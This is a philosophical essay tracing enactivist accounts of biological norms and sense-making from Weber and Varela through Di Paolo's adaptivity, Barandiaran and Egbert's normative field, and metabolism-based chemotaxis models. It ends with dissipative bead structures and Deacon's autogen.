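The appeal is quite strong as evidence about people. A man struggling to breathe does not need an onlooker to tell him that air would be good for him. Maturana could answer that the man is his own observer, since on the 1970 view values arise as comments people make on their own behaviour. But the need for air seems to come before any comment, and newborns fight for breath without being able to describe anything.

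The argument is much harder to extend to bacteria. Weber and Varela point to bacteria that swim away from a chemical repellent, and say that we can understand such behaviour from our own case. Bacteria do resemble people in that they produce themselves and can die, but they lack a nervous system and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. Jonas held that inwardness began with life. Thompson does not, and thinks that a cell can make sense of its surroundings without being conscious. His position is easier to believe, but it weakens the appeal to experience. People know from their own case a *felt* wish to go on living. Without the feeling, it isn't clear that a bacterium has a wish at all, rather than just the self-maintenance that everyone had already granted. Later critics have therefore accused Jonas of projecting human experience onto other organisms.

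The saying that life can only be known by life does not show that organisms have purposes of their own. Thompson takes it as a claim about what makes knowledge of life possible. Perhaps only creatures that can feel cold would have come up with the idea of temperature, but it doesn't follow that a cold stone feels anything. In the same way, it might take a living being to notice organisms, but that being could still be reading purposes into them. That would leave us close to Kant's claim about how people have to judge organisms.

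The comparison with causes can also be used against Weber and Varela. Even if people learned about causes from their own efforts, physicists explain how one billiard ball moves another without supposing that the ball makes an effort. A biologist could likewise explain how an organism maintains itself without supposing that it wishes to live. Maturana and Varela had done more or less that in the 1970s.

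Weber and Varela add that this teleology is not absolute, but that does not seem to answer these doubts. It is objective, they write, "only insofar as an organism is a center", one that forms itself out of matter and has an *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the surroundings as they exist for a particular animal. If "center" means a network that produces itself, critics can accept that an organism is a centre and still ask why it has purposes. If it means something for which things matter, Weber and Varela are assuming what premise 4 was supposed to establish.

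### Points of view and scales

Premises 5 and 6 are easier to accept once one grants premise 4. If a bacterium's continued existence is good for it, then so is the sugar that keeps it alive. But Weber and Varela tie value both to what an encounter means for the organism's survival and to whether the organism approaches or escapes, and these can conflict. If a poison attracts a bacterium, the poison is bad for it judged by survival but good judged by approach. An organism with norms of its own ought to be able to get things wrong, so survival seems the better test. But then the bacterium's behavior no longer determines whether the poison is good or bad for it.

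The argument also doesn't establish a "scale of value." Staying alive is all or nothing, so under a norm that only rules out death, every state in which the bacterium survives would be equally good. Barrett finds the paper ambiguous about whether it goes beyond the proscriptive norms of 1991. Weber and Varela deny that they mean survival for its own sake, and quote Jonas's remark that the question is not duration as such but "duration of what?" But they don't say what would make one way of enduring better than another. Enactivists still disagree about whether norms of survival are enough.

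Thompson (2011) says that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and "more of it is better than less". But he had come to think that minimal self-production (autopoiesis) is not enough to make things better or worse for a system. Some chemical systems produce and repair their own boundary but have no metabolism inside it. They can't detect whether a concentration is rising or falling and change course, as a bacterium does. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela had described a similar case, in which the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi's group made tiny droplets that host a reaction producing the molecules of the droplet's surface. Varela presented such systems as coming close to minimal autopoiesis. If they achieve it, the 2002 argument implies that they have a point of view and a scale of value, even though they can't move towards what sustains them.

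## 2005 to 2010: from staying alive to better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to supply the missing scale of better and worse in a 2005 paper, "Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency". He objected that autopoiesis is all or nothing. It distinguishes a living bacterium from a dead one, but it can't by itself make one living state worse than another.

He also distinguished withstanding a disturbance from doing something about it. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, repeat the point that an autopoietic system could be robust without monitoring its own state. The loop in the 1974 simulation seems to be robust in this way, since nothing in it detects a gap or speeds up repairs when there are several.

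### Adaptivity, clause by clause

Di Paolo called the missing capacity adaptivity. Roughly, an adaptive system can tell when it is heading for the edge of its viability region and can do something about it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, quote his full definition and call it perhaps the most complete and explicit one available. Its clauses do different jobs:

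- A system has the capacity "in some circumstances". A bacterium that copes with hunger but not with boiling water can still be adaptive.
- The system regulates "its states and its relation to the environment". It may change its own chemistry, for example, or swim somewhere else.
- It has to do this when its states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability". A well-fed cell may ignore a small loss.
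- Near the boundary, "tendencies are distinguished and acted upon" according to whether they lead towards it or away from it. This clause rules out mere robustness. It also makes the direction of change matter, and not just the system's present state.
- The system reverses the tendencies that lead towards the boundary, or at least weakens them, so that it does not arrive there "with an outward velocity". The response therefore has to work. A system that detects a danger and then makes it worse is not adaptive.

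### The cell that drifts and the cell that turns

To illustrate the definition, suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches 0. It loses 1 unit an hour in the shade and gains 1 unit an hour in the light. Whether it has 4 units or 1, the cell still produces its own parts and membrane, so it is equally autopoietic. But in the shade it will die in four hours if it has 4 units and in one hour if it has 1.

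Two such cells start in the shade with 4 units each, and two hours later both are down to 2. A current then carries one of them into the light. The other has a mechanism that makes it turn and swim when its store falls to 2, and it reaches the light almost at once. After two more hours both are back at 4. The record of stores is the same for both cells: 4, 3, 2, 3, 4. Yet only the cell that turned regulated itself. Without the current, the drifting cell would be dead by now. Adaptivity therefore depends on what a system would do if things went differently, which a record of survival doesn't show.

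Barandiaran and Egbert ask how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close". The question is hard because the answer depends on the cell's surroundings. A cell that turns at 2 units may be safe in a pond where the light is near, but it dies on the way if the light is three hours' swim away.

It is also unclear whether a cell with 4 units in the shade is better off than a cell with 1 unit in the light. The cell in the shade is further from death, but if nothing changes it will die in four hours, while the other will keep gaining. Di Paolo's definition includes both distance and direction but doesn't combine them into one ranking. It also gives no reason to prefer 40 units to 30 if both are quite safe. Barrett therefore finds that the work on adaptivity and agency clarifies how self-production leads to sense-making, but leaves it unclear whether enactive norms do more than rule things out.

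Does the example show a norm in the cell, or only a mechanism that people approve of? The cell responds differently to a falling store and a rising one, and it would do so with nobody watching. The distinction between the two is therefore in the cell, even if the word "regulates" is an observer's description. On the view Maturana and Varela held in the 1970s, only an observer of the whole sequence can say that the cell regulates itself, but that conclusion seems hasty.

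However, the mechanism doesn't settle whether a falling or a rising store is bad for the cell. A mutant that swam away from the light whenever its store fell would distinguish falling from rising just as well as the other cell does, and it would die. Di Paolo's definition excludes the mutant because its response fails to keep it alive, but that makes the response a fault only if dying is bad for the cell. If death is bad for a cell, then so is a falling store. Adaptivity does not explain why death is bad for it, which Weber and Varela had tried to establish by talking of self-affirmation.

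Enactivists also disagree about the drifting cell. *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, by Di Paolo and his co-authors, says that autopoiesis alone is enough for "metabolic value", and that a system needs adaptivity only to appraise that value. It defines value as "the extent to which a situation affects the viability" of a precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity. On this definition the shade is bad for the drifting cell, although the cell cannot tell. It also seems to follow that adaptivity isn't what makes 1 unit worse than 4, since a cell with 1 unit is closer to death whether or not it can respond.

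By 2011 Thompson had reached a stricter view, that norms need more than autopoiesis. He added that without adaptivity a thing is not recognizably living. If so, Maturana and Varela were wrong to say that every autopoietic physical system is alive. The more generous view fits ordinary cases well, since carbon monoxide is bad for a sleeping man even though he can't detect it. But Thompson could reply that the man regulates himself in many other ways, whereas the drifting cell, as described, doesn't regulate itself at all.

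### Operational closure and precariousness

Machines can seem adaptive too. If a flat battery counts as the boundary, a robot vacuum cleaner stays away from it by returning to its dock when its battery runs low. But a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, which can sit unused for a month and work as before once someone charges it. Enactivists want norms to belong to a system that has to keep itself in existence, and they describe such a system with two further concepts.

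One is operational closure. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, a system is operationally closed if each of its processes has other processes in the system among its enabling conditions. Such a system can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it takes in sugar and gives out waste. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde added that each process must also enable at least one other process in the system.

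Sunlight, for example, enables an alga's chemistry but doesn't depend on it, so the sun is part of the surroundings. The alga's shadow depends on the alga but enables nothing in it, so it isn't part of the system either. Making enzymes and building the membrane are part of the alga because each process depends on the network and helps to sustain it. If the test works, nobody has to choose where the alga ends. This makes more precise the 1972 claim that an autopoietic system has an identity of its own.

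The other concept is precariousness. In a precarious network, each process would run down if the others stopped supporting it. A cell's enzymes break down, for instance, and only the cell's own activity replaces them. *Making sense of sense making* (2012) combines the two concepts by defining an autonomous system as one that is open to flows of energy, is operationally closed, and "actively generates and sustains its identity under precarious conditions".

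Autonomy in this sense is broader than autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) explain that Varela introduced it in 1979 as a generalization of self-production. Thompson's book *Mind in Life* (2007) adopted Varela's definition. As the philosopher Michael Wheeler quotes it, an autonomous system's processes must depend on one another, make the system a unity "in whatever domain they exist", and determine how it can interact with its environment. In a cell the domain is chemical, but *Making sense of sense making* lists the nervous system as another candidate.

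Thompson therefore kept a definition that Varela wrote when he still denied that organisms have purposes, and used it in a theory in which they do. The three conditions do not mention running down or self-regulation, but Thompson made both explicit in his later work.

The broader concept seems to include odd cases such as a candle flame, which isn't autopoietic. The flame's heat melts the wax, the melted wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. Each process depends on another and enables another, and all of them soon stop if one does, so the flame seems to be closed and precarious in the sense of *Defining Agency*. If it also counts as having an identity, then a draught is bad for it on Di Paolo and colleagues' definition of value, which is hard to believe.

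There are two ways to avoid this result. Wheeler's paraphrase of *Mind in Life* requires an autonomous network to produce and maintain its own boundary, which would exclude the flame. Thompson's 2011 view would also exclude it, because the flame doesn't respond when its wax runs low.

### How sense-making is supposed to follow

The school's argument for sense-making no longer needs to mention desire. Closure makes an organism an individual. This individual is precarious, so it can continue only under certain conditions. If it is also adaptive, it changes how it interacts with its surroundings depending on whether those conditions are improving or getting worse. Things around it are then significant to it as help or threats to its continuation. Di Paolo and colleagues describe sense-making as fundamentally "the evaluation of the consequences of interaction for the conservation of an identity".

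This account handles mistakes better than the 2002 paper did, because Di Paolo and colleagues tie value only to the effect on viability and treat what the organism approaches separately. In their example, a bacterium swims up a gradient of saccharine as it would a gradient of sugar. They describe this as deception, in which the cell gives significance to a sign that has no immediate relation to its metabolism.

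The turning cell responds to a fall in its store without weighing up consequences, and that response usually helps it survive. Calling this an "evaluation" is harmless if the word means only that the cell's responses track its viability, but the argument doesn't establish that the cell judges its situation to be bad.

### Against built-in values

A biologist might offer a simpler account, in which evolution built values into organisms. Di Paolo and colleagues' main example of this account is the "value systems" in the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection. These are groups of neurons that evolution specifies before birth. They signal when behaviour is going well, and the signal guides learning. For instance, a value system for reaching would become active as the hand neared its target.

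They object that such a module can't be what makes anything good or bad. If genetic code could make food good, a mutation in it could make poison good, even for the mutant that the poison killed. They find this absurd, and argue that poison is bad because of what it does to the whole organism. They also describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until his metabolism relies on it. He survives doses that would kill most people, and would now die without the drug. Its value for him has reversed because his body has changed, not because of a change in how a module evaluates the drug.

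These examples count against the view that the signal *is* the value. They don't count against the more modest view that the module estimates a value it did not create, as a fuel gauge can be right or wrong about how much fuel is in the tank. A simulation by Rohde and Di Paolo gives some reason to doubt the modest view as well.

They used artificial evolution to produce a neural network for a simulated two-wheeled robot with two light sensors, each of which was either on or off. The robot had to approach a series of lights and produce a signal showing how well the approach was going. It did both, and when the researchers examined the neurons behind the signal, they found that activity in the left sensor raised it and activity in the right sensor lowered it. This makes sense only given how the robot moves. It turns right until both sensors detect the light, approaches with the light passing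 in and out of the right sensor's range, and finally circles the light with only the left sensor on. Having only the left sensor on therefore indicates that the robot has reached the light.

In a second experiment, Di Paolo and colleagues let the connections between the sensors and the motors change to maximize the signal. The robot's performance quickly got worse, and it ended up moving in a large circle that avoided the light. If the signal had been a reliable guide, the robot should have kept its skill or improved. But changing the movements changed what the signal meant, which changed the movements further. They call this "semantic drift".

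They claim only that value systems built this way aren't guaranteed to work without further assumptions, and they grant that a signal can keep its meaning in a robot with rigid wiring and a limited range of behaviour. A sensor that measured the distance to the light directly would presumably have avoided the problem too. The experiment shows that someone who finds neurons whose activity goes up with success can't assume that these neurons could teach the animal how to succeed, but it doesn't show that brains have no value systems.

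In 2000, Di Paolo had simulated another kind of robot. Its artificial neurons adjusted their connections to keep their own activity within a target range, much as animals in Ashby's account keep their blood sugar within limits. Artificial evolution selected networks that both stayed in range and steered towards light. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light but eventually approached it again, although its ancestors had never experienced such a swap. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that light has positive value for this robot, and that the value emerges from the robot's whole activity rather than from one module.

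The recovery is impressive, but the conclusion is doubtful. The experimenter chose both the target range and the task. If he had selected networks that stayed in range while avoiding light, a robot that recovered from the swap would presumably have gone back to avoiding it. The neurons also still exist after they leave their range, so the network isn't precarious in the way a cell is. Di Paolo and colleagues call the robot only a first step towards a model of sense-making. In 2009, two of them and Barandiaran went further, saying that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not count as a model of agency.

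### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* is an attempt to say what separates an agent from something that merely moves. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must define itself as an individual (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction according to norms of its own (normativity). They test the conditions on five cases:

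| Case | Individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

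The kitten example shows that something can be good for a system that isn't acting. The mother warms the kitten, but the kitten's own body determines what temperature it needs.

On individuality, they argue that an observer can't be what makes every agent an individual, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to mark it out, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore exist without an observer's help, but this doesn't establish that bacteria are among them. The case for bacteria still rests on operational closure.

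Asymmetry turns out to be surprisingly hard to define. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will statistics on which changes come first always identify the agent. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through almost the same motions, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

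$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p=H_T(S), \quad p\in Q$$

Here *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each state changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. In the last, the agent's own state changes one of those conditions, *p*, during some period *T*. Unlike the person who slips, the diver makes such a change. Her leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down.

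The equations still leave some decisions to the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it. They say they would like a more principled test. Until there is one, a critic can say that the modeller partly decides where to draw the line between acting and merely interacting.

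Their argument for normativity starts from the fact that a bacterium can fail to reach sugar, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. They trace this possibility of failure to precariousness. Whatever an organism is doing, they say, there is something it "ought to do" for itself if it is to go on existing. This claim is conditional, so it leaves the same gap as in the 2002 argument. A flame also needs oxygen if it is to go on burning, but nobody infers that it ought to get oxygen.

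Their full definition of an agent combines the earlier concepts. An autonomous system is a network of processes that sustain one another and would otherwise run down. They count such a system as an agent if it adjusts its interaction with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They deliberately do not require metabolism, so that habits or patterns of brain activity might qualify.

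A petrol engine idling in a parked car is a hard case for this definition. The spark ignites the fuel, the burning fuel turns the crankshaft, the crankshaft drives the alternator, and the alternator supplies electricity for the spark. If one of these processes fails, the others eventually stop. When the engine slows, a controller lets in more air and fuel, which keeps it from stalling. The engine seems to meet every condition, yet hardly anyone would say that stalling is bad for it.

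Barandiaran and colleagues answer in a footnote that the regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a subsystem that follows a fixed norm. That would exclude the engine, whose controller is such a subsystem, but it might also exclude some bacteria. A bacterium that swims toward saccharine gets no food from it, which suggests that its steering works partly on its own. This may be why their table specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to treat reflexes and other useful behaviour produced by mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism.

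They also ask how a system could be "sensitive" to its own norms when those norms arise from the organization of the whole network and no single part contains them. Barandiaran and Egbert later treated this as the problem of connecting the processes that establish an organism's norms with the behaviour that follows those norms.

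## 2010 to 2025: models of how an organism could follow its own norms

The conditions that keep a system alive may determine what is good for it without influencing what it does. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), by Nathaniel Barrett and two colleagues, uses radiation to illustrate this problem. A person can walk through lethal radiation without feeling anything. The radiation is bad for her, but it doesn't affect where she walks because she can't detect it.

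Barandiaran and Egbert address this problem with a distinction from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. Norm-establishing processes determine what is good or bad for a system, while norm-following processes bring its behaviour into line with what is good for it. Most earlier models covered only one of the two. In some, the researcher set the limits of survival and studied how behaviour kept within them, much as Di Paolo chose the target range for his light-seeking robot's neurons. In others, a simulated metabolism produced the limits, but the system didn't adjust its behaviour to them.

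### How a metabolism can set its own limits

The model that Barandiaran and Egbert built to connect the two starts with a metabolism reduced to two quantities. [A] is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the metabolism, which they treat as a single self-producing substance, the autocatalyst. [F] is the concentration of food. Two molecules of A can turn one molecule of F into a third A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays into waste. The concentration of A therefore changes at this rate:

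$$\frac{d[A]}{dt}=\frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2}-\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6}-k_d[A]$$

The first term is growth, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. The constants *k_f* and *k_d* are 1, and *k_b* is 0.45.

Growth depends on the square of [A], because two molecules of A take part in it, while decay depends only on [A], so decay outpaces growth when there is little A. If food stays at 1.4, the threshold between losing and gaining A is an [A] of about 1.76. A cell that starts at 2 gains A, at first by 0.2 per unit of time, and climbs towards 7.57, where decay and the backward reaction cancel out growth. A cell that starts at 1.5 loses A, at first by about 0.18 per unit of time, until none is left.

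The tipping point moves as food changes, and with too little food there isn't one. Setting the rate to zero and dividing by [A] leaves a quadratic equation, and it has two solutions only when

$$[F]>\frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}}\approx 1.09$$

Below that level the cell will die however much A it starts with. The modellers chose the constants but not the boundary between surviving and dying, which follows from how fast the reactions run. Ashby, by contrast, had to find an animal's limits by experiment.

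Barandiaran and Egbert then divide the states in which the cell is alive into three regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food stays as it is. In the precarious region, it will die unless the food changes. In the terminal region, it will die whatever happens to the food. According to the equation, a big enough jump in food would rescue any cell with some A left. To get a terminal region, they therefore assume that something, such as the permeability of the cell's membrane, limits how fast [F] can rise inside the cell.

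### The normative field

Barandiaran and Egbert measure how badly off a precarious cell is by the slowest steady increase in food that would bring it into the viable region before it was too late. At each precarious state, they draw an arrow that points towards more food and whose length is that rate of increase. These arrows make up the normative field. The viable region has no arrows, because a cell there needs no change.

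The arrows are longest where both food and A are scarce. The equation implies that when [A] is 1.5, food has to reach about 1.56 before [A] stops falling. When [A] is 0.5, food has to reach about 4.08. A cell with little A therefore needs more food, and it has less time to get it.

The field also provides a way to weigh a cell's store against its conditions, which Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity left open. A cell with an [A] of 7 and an [F] of 1 will die if nothing changes, while a cell with an [A] of 1.2 and an [F] of 2 will grow. Only the first cell has an arrow, so it counts as worse off despite its larger store. Failure is also a matter of degree in this model, and a cell can recover from it. But the field does not rank viable states against one another.

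An arrow describes what would happen to a cell under other conditions, so nothing in the cell's present state specifies it. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore call norms "virtual" and deny that they cause or regulate anything. Maturana and Varela had said much the same about purposes. But once an observer has chosen which variables to include, the arrows depend on the reaction rates and not on what she wants from the cell, so it is hard to maintain that they exist only in her description.

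Even so, the arrows only show what the cell needs *if* it is to survive. David Hume objected that no statement about how things are implies how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert reply, following Kant, that a thing's norms come from the conditions that make its existence possible. But an ice cube has such conditions too, and the equation would also apply to a suitable reaction in a flask. They grant in a footnote that a single self-producing reaction may not be enough to make a biological individual. The model shows how a norm could have precise content and come in degrees, provided the system is already the kind of thing that has norms.

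### Swimming with the field

Researchers then let the cell move. In one version of the model, it swims in two dimensions around a peak of food. Every 0.01 time units, it compares the current food level with the previous one, with a small random error, and tumbles only if the level seems to have fallen.

Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behaviour whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. A cell that swims towards less food when it needs more goes against its norm. They say one could measure how closely behaviour matches the field, but they report no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is the paths of three simulated cells, each followed for 5 time units.

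One of the cells starts in the precarious region, heads for the food, turns away from it for a while and then reaches the viable region. It leaves that region once before returning for good. Another cell first moves slightly against the gradient. It later swims towards the food, but by then it has too little A left, and it enters the terminal region while still heading for the food. The third cell stays alive.

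So a cell can follow its norm and still die. A simplified version shows when this happens. Here the cell always swims straight towards the food, and its distance from the peak, *x*, determines its food supply:

$$[F]=2e^{-x^2}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=-0.1x$$

The cell's precarious states divide into an adaptive region, from which it reaches the food in time, and a futile region, from which it dies on the way. The boundary between them depends on the cell's metabolism, how fast it swims and how the food is laid out. "Futile" seems the right word, because a drowning man who swims towards a shore he can't reach is not making a mistake.

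The definition is less clear about the cell that first swam the wrong way, because Barandiaran and Egbert don't say over what period to measure the correlation. In its last moments, the cell's behaviour follows the norm, but over its whole life the correlation might be weak or even negative.

### Following a norm blindly

The swimming cell responds only to the food around it. It would steer the same way with half as much A, or with a different metabolism. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that a system can follow its norms "blindly", and that theirs does, because the processes that establish the norm have no effect on the processes that produce the movement. The cell still follows its norm because, in this model, more food is always good for it. If too much food made it burst, it would still swim toward food and die.

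They also concede that the environment fully determines what the cell does. The cell is therefore arguably not an active source of the interaction, which *Defining Agency* requires an agent to be. They suggest making the cell's movement respond to [A] as well, so that the state of its metabolism affects where it goes.

### When metabolism drives movement

An earlier model had connected metabolism and movement. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria that find food without any sensors. Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals, and most research on it assumes that metabolism plays no part in the steering. This assumption goes back to the biologist Julius Adler, who reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolize and ignores some that it can. On the standard view, receptors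 in the membrane detect a chemical and send a signal to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, and metabolism builds this machinery but does not influence it from moment to moment.

Other bacteria behave differently. *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't metabolize. If it can no longer metabolize one kind of food, it loses its attraction only to that food.

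In the 2010 model, each cell takes in a material resource and an energy resource and turns them into a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place. A hungry cell makes little catalyst, so it mostly swims in straight lines until it comes across food. Unlike the cell in the later model, it never compares one food level with another.

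Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square and varied what was in it. When food was concentrated in one place, the cells gathered there. When a second kind of food was available everywhere, at half the peak concentration of the first, they no longer gathered, because they had enough food to keep them tumbling where they were. When two corners each held a different food, the cells gathered in both. Adding a chemical that blocked the use of one food made them leave that food's corner but not the other. Cells also moved away from a toxin that interfered with their metabolism, though they had no sensor for it.

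In another experiment, the cells could use a certain food only after picking up a different chemical on the far side of the square. The food attracted only the cells that had picked up that chemical. Finally, the researchers set up two resources that increased in different directions, with a toxin in the middle. Over 50 runs, 5,000 cells ended up mainly where the combined effect of all three let their metabolism run well, not where either resource was most plentiful.

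In these simulations, a chemical's effect on the cell's metabolism determines how the cell responds to it. Saccharin, which deceives the bacterium in Di Paolo and colleagues' example, would not make such a cell stop, because it would yield no catalyst. Egbert and colleagues point out that the cell can also respond suitably to chemicals that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered. This is an advantage over a fixed set of receptors, because natural selection can't have given a cell a detector for a completely new poison.

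The model is a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose its parameters by hand to produce the effects, and say that someone still needs to check how much the results depend on these choices. The simulated cells also use no energy to swim, so a cell whose metabolism has almost stopped keeps swimming and can recover if it happens to reach food. Swimming helps sustain the cell's metabolism but hardly depends on it, so the model leaves out part of what enactivists mean by precariousness.

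It also shows that letting metabolism influence movement is not enough for norm-following. If the researchers had made the catalyst prevent tumbling instead of causing it, well-fed cells would have left the food, and starving cells would have tumbled on the spot until they died. Metabolism would have influenced movement just as much, but in the wrong direction. The researchers chose the direction of that influence when they built the model.

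According to *The Challenge of Normativity*, this line of work showed how metabolism and movement could be integrated but has not led to a description of a real system that integrates them. That may be a little harsh, since Egbert and colleagues mention fumarate as well as *Azospirillum*. Fumarate is a product of metabolism that acts directly on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, as the catalyst does in their model. But they say that nobody had yet tested whether bacteria actually find food this way.

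### Is it better to sense food or metabolism?

A cell that senses only its own metabolism has a different limitation, since it can't tell directly how much food there is. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) compared four ways in which a cell could control its food supply. He used much the same metabolism as in the model with the normative field, but made the cell burst if it accumulated too much A. Without this rule, getting as much food as possible would always have been the best policy. He imposed this upper limit, unlike the lower one, and acknowledged that modern bacteria may rarely or never die from overfeeding.

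Egbert tuned each behaviour to keep the cell alive from as many starting states as possible. The first cell responds only to food, and always moves towards a food level of 1.12. It does quite well, but if it starts starved in rich surroundings, it moves away from the food and dies. If it had first gone where there was even more food, it would have built up enough A to survive at its usual food level.

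The second cell responds only to [A], seeking more food when [A] is below 4 and less when it is above. It survives from some starting states that kill the first cell. From others, it keeps increasing its food until [A] reaches 4, and by then there is so much food that the cell bursts before it can reduce it. The second cell survives from fewer starting states than the first, so responding to its own metabolism doesn't necessarily make a cell better at staying alive.

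The third cell gets more food only when [A] is falling. This works better than what the first two cells do, because the rate at which A changes depends on both the food and the amount of A. But some of these cells come to rest at the tipping point between growth and decline, where a small disturbance could kill them. The fourth cell behaves like the third when [A] is low and like the first when it is high. It survived from the most starting states and ended up furthest from death.

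This fits the idea of a normative field, in which the change a cell needs depends on both [A] and [F], so a behaviour that responds to only one of them will sometimes be wrong. Egbert suggests that the same is true of most metabolisms in which growth is not proportional to food.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama instead locate norms and errors in the organization of perception and action, where a pattern of behaviour depends on other patterns that support it. If the same organization produces the behaviour and sets its norms, the behaviour is more likely to follow those norms. But what that organization needs to continue may differ from what the body needs, as when a smoking habit persists while harming the smoker's health.

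### The beads that seem to forage

*The Challenge of Normativity* holds that behaviour is normatively guided only if a present response to better and worse helps to guide it. Behaviour that usually turns out well because of luck or a history of natural selection does not qualify. The paper's model is a felt preference, such as the vague discomfort that makes someone shift in a chair before she knows what is wrong. It asks what could do the same job in a simple organism that feels nothing, and one of the candidates it considers is not alive.

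De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, put aluminium beads 4 millimetres wide in a dish of shallow oil. They fixed one electrode about 5 centimetres above the oil and put a grounded ring electrode in the dish. When they applied between 15,000 and 30,000 volts, the beads formed branching chains, or "trees", that carried charge to the ring.

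The trees then sway and travel along the ring. If someone holds a tree where there is little charge and then lets go, it crosses the dish to where there is more. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, compare this "energy-seeking" with the way living things look for food. They add that such structures can restore themselves after damage.

The swaying can be explained without saying that the tree seeks anything. Charge from the upper electrode collects on the surface of the oil, and the tree drains the charge near it. The remaining charge pulls on the beads, so the tip of the tree swings over and drains that area too, while charge builds up again where the tip was before. De Bari and colleagues wrote equations for a single bead under these forces, and the simulated bead swung back and forth as the real trees do.

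They nevertheless think that the trees' behaviour has a direction. Entropy production is roughly the rate at which a process uses up a difference in energy, here by turning electrical energy into heat. For the beads, it is

$$\Sigma=\frac{VI}{T}$$

where *V* is the voltage, *I* the current and *T* the temperature. The voltage and temperature stay practically constant during a trial, so entropy production rises and falls with the current. It increases sharply when a tree forms, and De Bari and colleagues find that the trees tend towards behaviour that increases it. They call this functional, because higher entropy production seems to make the tree more stable.

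A tree that holds together carries more current, so in this dish lasting longer and producing more entropy go together. An onlooker might well conclude that the tree is trying to preserve itself, but *The Challenge of Normativity* raises the possibility that its survival is only a means to higher entropy production. Testing this would require a dish in which the beads carried more current after coming apart. If the beads came apart in that dish, it would mean that self-preservation had never directed them.

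It isn't certain that the beads follow entropy production either. The idea that they do rests on the maximum entropy production principle, a disputed hypothesis that systems driven by a flow of energy tend towards states that produce entropy as fast as possible. Kondepudi and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. A resistor under constant voltage heats up, which increases its resistance, so the current drops and entropy production falls.

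Results can also depend on which part of a system one measures. *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* describes a similar experiment with carbon nanotubes in a fluid, connected in series with a resistor. Entropy production in the fluid came close to the maximum possible in that circuit. For the fluid and resistor together it never did, because that would have required the fluid to have no resistance. The bead trees may be similar, in that electrical forces move the beads and the researchers choose the quantity that the movement appears to maximize. This resembles Maturana and Varela's argument about purpose, and it seems to me more convincing for beads than for bacteria.

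It is also unclear whether the tree is an individual. The tree changes how charge is distributed over the oil, and the charge affects what the tree does, so the tree partly shapes the influence on its own behavior. But the experimenters set the voltage, the size of the dish and the thickness of the oil, none of which the tree affects. The tree also has no boundary of its own. *The Challenge of Normativity* leaves the question open, but concludes that if the tree is not an autonomous individual, its preservation is just a lucky result of how the experimenters set up the dish.

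### The autogen

The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a system that controls more of its own conditions. His autogen is a hypothetical set of molecules in which two processes support each other. In one, catalysts help produce one another. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell, as they do in viruses. The catalysts produce the shell molecules as a by-product, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the catalysts can produce more shell molecules, which can enclose them again.

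Either process would soon stop on its own, because the reactions would use up their materials or the catalysts would drift away, and the shell molecules would run out. Deacon thinks a system has norms only if it interferes with such tendencies and redirects them towards its own continuation. On his view, the bead trees merely benefit from a tendency that will eventually break them down.

Deacon also doubts that operational closure is enough to make something an individual. He argues that even if a network's processes depend on one another, they might be one lasting thing only to an observer. In the autogen, the same arrangement holds the parts together and repairs them, so he thinks the autogen is a unit for its own parts, not just for an observer.

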